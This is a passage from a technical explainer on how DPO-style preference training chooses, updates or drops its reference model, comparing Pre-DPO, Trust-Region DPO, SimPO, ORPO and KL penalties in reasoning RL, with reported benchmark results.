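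Sampling takes time because the model has to generate answers one token at a time, and the reference model must stay available to score them.

Unlabelled samples show that a model has started to say "Melbourne", but not whether "Melbourne" is a good answer. The KL term penalizes every departure from the reference, including improvements. To learn which departures are worth keeping, the model needs new labels from people, a judge model or a reward model, as in the online version of DPO that Mistral uses. PPO, which scores every new sample with a reward model, still had a higher win rate on the Reddit summaries than Hybrid Preference Optimization.

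## Choosing, updating or dropping the reference model

Most DPO runs use the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference, but the loss works with any model that can assign probabilities to the answers. The reference model contributes a single number per pair, the reference margin Δ_ref. Researchers have taken this number from a stronger model, recomputed it during training, or left it out.

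The choice affects how hard training pushes at first and where it settles. Take the Canberra pair with β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 and a trained model that starts with probabilities of 0.20 for Canberra, 0.70 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne:

| Reference model | Δ_ref | Weight at the first step | Trained model's margin at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | −1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
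| A better model (0.65, 0.31, 0.04) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 2.75 |
| None | 0 | 0.65 | 2.00 |

The optimum is always 2 above Δ_ref, so a better reference gives a higher target. Dropping the reference also raises the target here because the starting model ranks this pair wrongly, but it would lower the target for a pair the model ranked correctly.

### Stronger references

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, first kept the usual reference and varied β. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback, one built on Mistral and the other, Tülu 2, on Llama 2. The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2:

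| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tülu 2, win rate | Tülu 2, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | Degenerate | 68.0% |

The best values of β were 0.01 to 0.02, well below the 0.1 that the Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams had used. The models broke down at values not much lower, and ranking accuracy kept rising even as the answers got worse. At small β, the probabilities of a few tokens had changed enormously, and the end-of-answer token had lost the most probability. This helps explain why the Mistral model's average answer length grew from 205 tokens to 359 at β = 0.01.

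Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference with one of two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (which scores 20.6% itself) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4%). They tried five values of β with each and reported the best:

| Trained model | Its own SFT model as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tülu 2 | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

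A stronger reference helped when it came from the same family as the trained model. The weaker of the two references improved Mistral more than the stronger one did, but it left Tülu 2 with a lower score than before training. In both successful combinations, the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times the best value with the SFT model as reference.

The large β may explain the similarity requirement. At β = 1, training settles within a few nats of the reference margin, unless the labels are nearly unanimous, so the trained model largely copies how strongly the reference prefers one answer to the other. That preference reflects both the quality of the answers and the phrasing the reference model tends to produce. A reference closely related to the model being trained shares many of its tendencies in phrasing, but an unrelated reference's margin may differ by tens of nats for reasons unrelated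 to the label, which pushes the pair's weight towards 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues offer similarity only as a possible explanation. They considered measuring it by KL divergence but expected the estimates to be too noisy.

The evidence comes from four combinations on one benchmark. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are less closely related than the two Mistral models and use different tokenizers, and the gain for Tülu 2 was under one point. The best Mistral result only about equals the reference model's own score, so anyone who can use that stronger model could deploy or fine-tune it instead.

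### A reference from the first attempt

A model's first training run can produce a similar but better reference. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains the SFT model once with DPO or SimPO, keeps the result as the reference, and then runs DPO from the original SFT model on the same data.

Pre-DPO treats the reference as a way to weight the data. In its second run, a pair starts above DPO's usual starting weight of 0.5 if the first run learned it well, and below 0.5 if the first run moved in the wrong direction on it. This is nearly the opposite of Hybrid-DPO, which adds weight to pairs that the reference gets wrong.

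There is also a simpler way to look at it. If both runs reached their optimum, the final model would be

π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β₁ + r(x, y)/β₂ )

which is what a single DPO run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ would produce. Two runs at β = 0.05 are equivalent, in theory, to one at 0.025. So Pre-DPO needs to beat DPO at a smaller β, not just at the same one.

Pan and colleagues did search for the best β and learning rate for every method. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

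| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 10.5% | 13.1% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 33.8% | 39.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.8% | 34.7% | 27.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.6% |

The second run helped every time, by 2.5 points on average. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DPO did best at β = 0.05 even though the search included 0.01, so a smaller β probably doesn't explain the three-point gain. This is less certain for the two SFT models, because DPO did best there at 0.005, the lowest value in the search, and might have done better at a lower one.

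Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. Two epochs of ordinary DPO use as much computation as Pre-DPO, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 35.2% after two epochs and 36.3% after one. Pan and colleagues also split UltraFeedback in half to test whether the reference has to be trained on the same data as the policy. On the first half, Pre-DPO scored 13.9% with a reference trained on the same data and 12.9% with one trained on different data, compared with 11.6% for DPO. On the second half, all three scores were between 13.8% and 14.1%, so the question is still open.

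### Several references at once

Another option is to penalise divergence from several models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives each reference π_i a weight α_i, with the weights summing to 1, and replaces the usual penalty with β Σ α_i KL(π ‖ π_i). The exact optimum turns out to be the ordinary one with a single combined reference, proportional to

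π₁(y|x)^α₁ · π₂(y|x)^α₂ · …

This is a weighted geometric mean. If a second reference gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.1 and Melbourne 0.3, the combined reference with equal weights gives them 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22. Le and colleagues (2024) had earlier approximated the objective and arrived at a harmonic mean, which gives 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24.

The combined reference is easy to use in DPO, because the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1 depends only on the prompt and cancels. The reference margin becomes the weighted average of the separate margins, here (−1.25 + 1.79)/2 = 0.27. Each extra reference requires another forward pass per answer, which can be run before training.

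The stated motive for using several references is to draw on the diversity of available models, but a very low probability from any one of them sharply lowers the geometric mean. If one reference gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the other 10⁻²⁰, their geometric mean is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, whereas a plain average would be 0.25. Several references could therefore help to rule out answers that any one of them rates very unlikely, but they are less suited to adding answers that only one of them rates likely. The analysis is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much this matters in practice.

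### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference as training goes on. Their Trust-Region DPO has two forms. The gradual form changes the reference model's weights after every step to

α · (trained model's weights) + (1 − α) · (old reference weights)

The periodic form copies the trained model into the reference every τ steps and leaves it alone in between.

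In DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its relative margin widens. Copying the trained model into the reference returns every relative margin to zero and every weight to 0.5, so pairs that had almost stopped affecting training affect it again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the purpose of updating the reference is to stop a KL penalty from growing until it dominates the loss, but the DPO loss has no separate penalty.

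Gorbatovski and colleagues hope that updating the reference model prevents over-optimisation. They suspect that once both answers in a pair have begun to lose probability, the flattening loss makes the decline hard to reverse, and that resetting the reference restores some curvature. They repeated the experiment with a small recurrent network described in the previous section, using 100 random seeds. With either kind of update, sequences outside the data lost probability instead of gaining it, and the preferred sequence became more likely.

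At α = 0.6, a value that worked well in tests, the gradual reference is on average about two thirds of a step behind the trained model. The relative margins therefore stay close to zero and the weights close to 0.5 throughout training. The resulting loss is almost the same as the unweighted loss that produced gibberish for Rafailov and colleagues, and it no longer has a finite target for any pair. Its success in the tests supports Kruzhilov's finding that the outcome of such training depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

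The results on real tasks are more mixed than those of the toy experiment. With Pythia-2.8B, both forms beat DPO on the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. But this was after a search over α and τ, and ordinary DPO had no equivalent search. Gorbatovski and colleagues then used the same α and τ for the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models, where Trust-Region DPO won four of the eight comparisons with DPO and lost the other four.

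The gains with Llama-3-8B look much larger. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% under DPO to 27.7% with periodic updates when training started from an SFT model, and from 40.3% to 42.8% when it started from the Instruct model. But Gorbatovski and colleagues ran only the Trust-Region experiments themselves. They took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper, whose set-up they copied, so differences between the two groups' runs may account for part of the gap.

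A better-controlled comparison varied β for both DPO and Trust-Region DPO on Pythia-2.8B and measured the KL divergence from the original SFT model. At small divergences, GPT-4 rated their answers about equally. At larger ones, DPO's ratings fell, while Trust-Region DPO's kept rising for a while and reached a higher peak. So the models trained with an updated reference benefited from drifting further, at least on the 150 provocative prompts in this test.

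### How resets add up

Each reset also removes the original model from the loss. If every round reaches its optimum at the same β and the next round uses the result as its reference, then n rounds have the same effect as one round at β/n. For the Canberra example at β = 0.5:

| Round | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
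| 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 1.54 |

The model stays close to its current reference in each round, but over successive rounds it approaches a model that always answers "Canberra". This is fine if the reward is right, but if the labels had favoured "Sydney" by mistake, the same rounds would have led to always answering "Sydney". In a practical example of this cumulative change, Kumar and colleagues ran safety training in stages, replacing the reference each time, and made unsafe tokens much less likely than standard DPO did.

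Staged training can use a fixed dataset or new answers. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes stepwise DPO (sDPO), which divides the preference data into parts, trains on them in turn and uses each resulting model as the reference for the next part. In iterative DPO, the current model instead writes new answers in each round, and a judge or reward model labels them. New answers help with the coverage problem, but labelling errors affect each round's model, which then becomes the next round's reference.

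Fu and Xue ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama-3.2-3B after randomly swapping the labels on 10% of the preference pairs. The win rate peaked in the second round and dropped in the third.

To fix this, they build each new reference from all the models trained so far. They average the models' weights, learning the coefficients by making the merged model favour preferred answers, and add a bonus for spreading the coefficients out. Without the bonus, nearly all the weight in the average went to one checkpoint, and the final model's answers beat the SFT model's 63.0% of the time. A moderate bonus raised this to 68.4%, while a large one, which made the average almost uniform, gave 64.8%. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate varied less, from 57.1% to 58.7%.

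Merging in earlier models slows the reference model's drift but doesn't stop it. It also requires storing a checkpoint per round. Fu and Xue appear to have chosen the size of the bonus using these same win rates, which would favour their method over iterative DPO and the other baselines. They report results for one small model.

Updating the reference model during training also takes more memory or compute than keeping it fixed, because the program can compute a fixed model's log-probabilities in advance. Gradual updates require a second full copy of the model in memory, while periodic updates require the program to recompute the log-probabilities for the upcoming data after each reset.

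### Leaving the reference out

Setting Δ_ref to zero reduces the DPO loss to −log σ(βΔ_θ). Liu and colleagues prove that this loss also corresponds to a reinforcement-learning objective, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Entropy is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the model's own answers, and it is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference that gives every possible answer the same probability.

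With three answers, such a reference is harmless. At β = 0.5, the optimum gives Canberra 0.79, compared with 0.65 when the mistaken SFT model is the reference, and the other two answers 0.11 each. In real text, however, almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. If 10¹⁰⁰ of the 10⁹⁴⁰ possible 200-token answers were good, the optimum would still be mostly gibberish unless good answers scored about 1,900β points higher than the rest. Offline training doesn't get near that optimum because it starts from a fluent model and runs briefly on fluent answers, but no term in the loss favours fluency.

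Liu and colleagues tried this bare loss on the Mistral model. With the best β, 100, the trained model scored 12.8%, against 16.3% with DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens, twice as long as with DPO. At that β, the loss puts full weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and almost none on the others. They also tried computing the reference log-probability from the answer without the prompt, which gave a score of 13.6%. They searched over β for all three losses.

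Successful methods put something in the reference's place. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token and a target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

SimPO subtracts the same γ for every pair, whereas DPO subtracts β·Δ_ref, which varies from pair to pair. SimPO also averages log-probabilities per token to cancel the effect of answer length, which the reference did in DPO. Pan and colleagues got their best results with β = 2.5 and γ between 1.0 and 1.4. At γ = 1.2, a pair's weight falls below 0.5 once the preferred answer's average log-probability is 0.48 nats per token higher than the other's, which makes its typical token about 1.6 times as likely. This β is much larger than DPO's because it multiplies a per-token average. For a 200-token answer, it amounts to 0.0125 per nat of total log-probability.

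The weight depends on how the model currently ranks the answers, not on how far it has moved. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are single tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, the pair starts with a weight of 0.99. This avoids the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues describe, but the loss doesn't measure how far the model has drifted.

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage, so there is no SFT model yet to serve as a reference. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives its loss as

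L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ log σ( log( p_w/(1 − p_w) ) − log( p_l/(1 − p_l) ) )

Here p_w and p_l are the geometric means of the two answers' token probabilities. The first term is the SFT loss per token on the preferred answer, and it keeps the model fluent. The second term compares the two answers' odds instead of their probabilities.

*ORPO* (2024) argues that a ratio of probabilities would suppress the dispreferred answer too strongly in a model that hasn't yet learned the domain. For example, if p_w is 0.7, a log-ratio of 2 requires lowering p_l to 0.09, while a log odds ratio of 2 requires lowering it only to 0.24. This difference depends on averaging over tokens, because the total probability of a long answer is so close to zero that its odds and its probability are practically equal.

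Haoran Xu and colleagues proposed Contrastive Preference Optimization for machine translation in 2024. It uses the bare loss plus an SFT term on the preferred answer. SLiC-HF, an earlier method covered in Liu, Fang and colleagues' *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), adds the same kind of term to a hinge loss on raw log-probabilities. The SFT term protects against the loss of fluency but, like the likelihood terms added to DPO, it keeps raising the probability of the preferred answers after the model has learned the preference.

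### Whether DPO or a reference-free loss does better

Pan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points when starting from SFT models, but lost by 2.5 and 0.5 points when starting from Instruct models. They searched over β and the learning rate for both losses, as well as γ for SimPO. Their results are more mixed than those in *SimPO*, which claims to beat existing methods consistently across training set-ups.

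Pan and colleagues trained the SFT models on the original UltraFeedback pairs, in which the shorter answer is on average 47% shorter than the longer one. They trained the Instruct models on pairs sampled from the Instruct models themselves, where the difference was 22% to 30%. They suggest that length normalisation therefore had less to correct in the Instruct runs. If so, much of SimPO's advantage comes from how it treats length, and less from dropping the reference.

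Tuning can easily reverse the ranking of ORPO and DPO. ORPO's Mistral model scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of the 13.4% scored by Zephyr, a DPO model trained at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues' DPO model, trained at β = 0.01, scored 16.3%. But they tuned only DPO and took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard, so their comparison favors DPO just as the earlier one favored ORPO. Their result refutes the claim that ORPO beats DPO in general, but it doesn't establish that DPO beats ORPO.

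Saving memory and computation is a more dependable reason to drop the reference, though the savings are smaller than they first appear. *SimPO* notes in a footnote that DPO can use as little memory as SimPO if the program runs the reference model separately from training.

### When the model samples its own answers

If a reference-free method stays stable because it trains on a dataset of fluent answers, it should have more trouble when the model trains on its own samples. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) test this in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They first show that the core of SimPO follows from the maximum-entropy objective, and that length normalisation and the margin γ are practical fixes added afterwards. They then optimise a similar objective with reinforcement learning. A reward model scores each sampled answer, and the code subtracts β times the answer's average log-probability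 per token. In the comparison runs, the code subtracts the usual KL penalty instead.

In one experiment, Pythia models were trained to summarise Reddit posts. With the KL penalty, training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ worked well. With the entropy bonus, all three models over-optimised at that rate, whatever the size of the bonus. At 10⁻⁷ the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably, but the 1-billion model did just as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its SFT version.

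Entropy rose in the runs that failed and fell in the stable ones. This makes sense because the bonus can reward a model for drifting into odd text. Each result comes from a single run, which may be why the middle-sized model did worst. The unequal settings don't undermine the conclusion, because Çağatan and Akgün gave the entropy method more chances to succeed by trying different bonus sizes and lower learning rates.

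### The KL term when a program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning involves the same choice. In mathematics or coding, a program can check the final answer, so the reward is much harder to exploit than a reward model's score. This weakens one of the main reasons for staying near a reference. A long chain of reasoning may also need to differ a lot from anything the SFT model would write.

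The penalty can also outweigh the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and β is 0.01. If a 10,000-token solution has an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token, the total is 100 nats, and the penalty cancels the whole reward. DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, removes the KL term. ProRL, published the same year by Nvidia researchers, keeps it but periodically makes the current model the new reference, which resets the penalty to zero. As in iterative DPO, this permits unlimited total drift over a long run, but the penalty still limits abrupt moves between resets.

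Large laboratories differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams removed it, while the Kimi K2 team still uses it. Olmo 3 is trained with a frozen reference in its DPO stage, then without one in reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, discouraging large gradients instead of distance from a reference did better than either keeping or removing the KL penalty, both on mathematics and with a reward model.

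*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against one another, collapsed without its KL term when the only reward came at the end. This result seems relevant here, but the models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured divergence from the snapshot that had just generated the samples rather than from a frozen reference. Such a penalty limits how far the model moves while it reuses one batch, but not how far it drifts in total. The researchers added it to strengthen the GRPO baseline. In their language-model runs on school mathematics, they gave GRPO and their own method the same KL penalty, so the comparison was fair to GRPO in that respect.

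*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (June 2026) also measures distance from the model that generated the samples. The paper's DRPO method scales the penalty on each token by the size of that token's advantage. DRPO outperformed a plain KL penalty in all six experiments, but both penalties used the same strength setting, δ = 12.5. Scaling changes how strong the penalty is at a given δ, so the plain penalty might have done better with a different δ.
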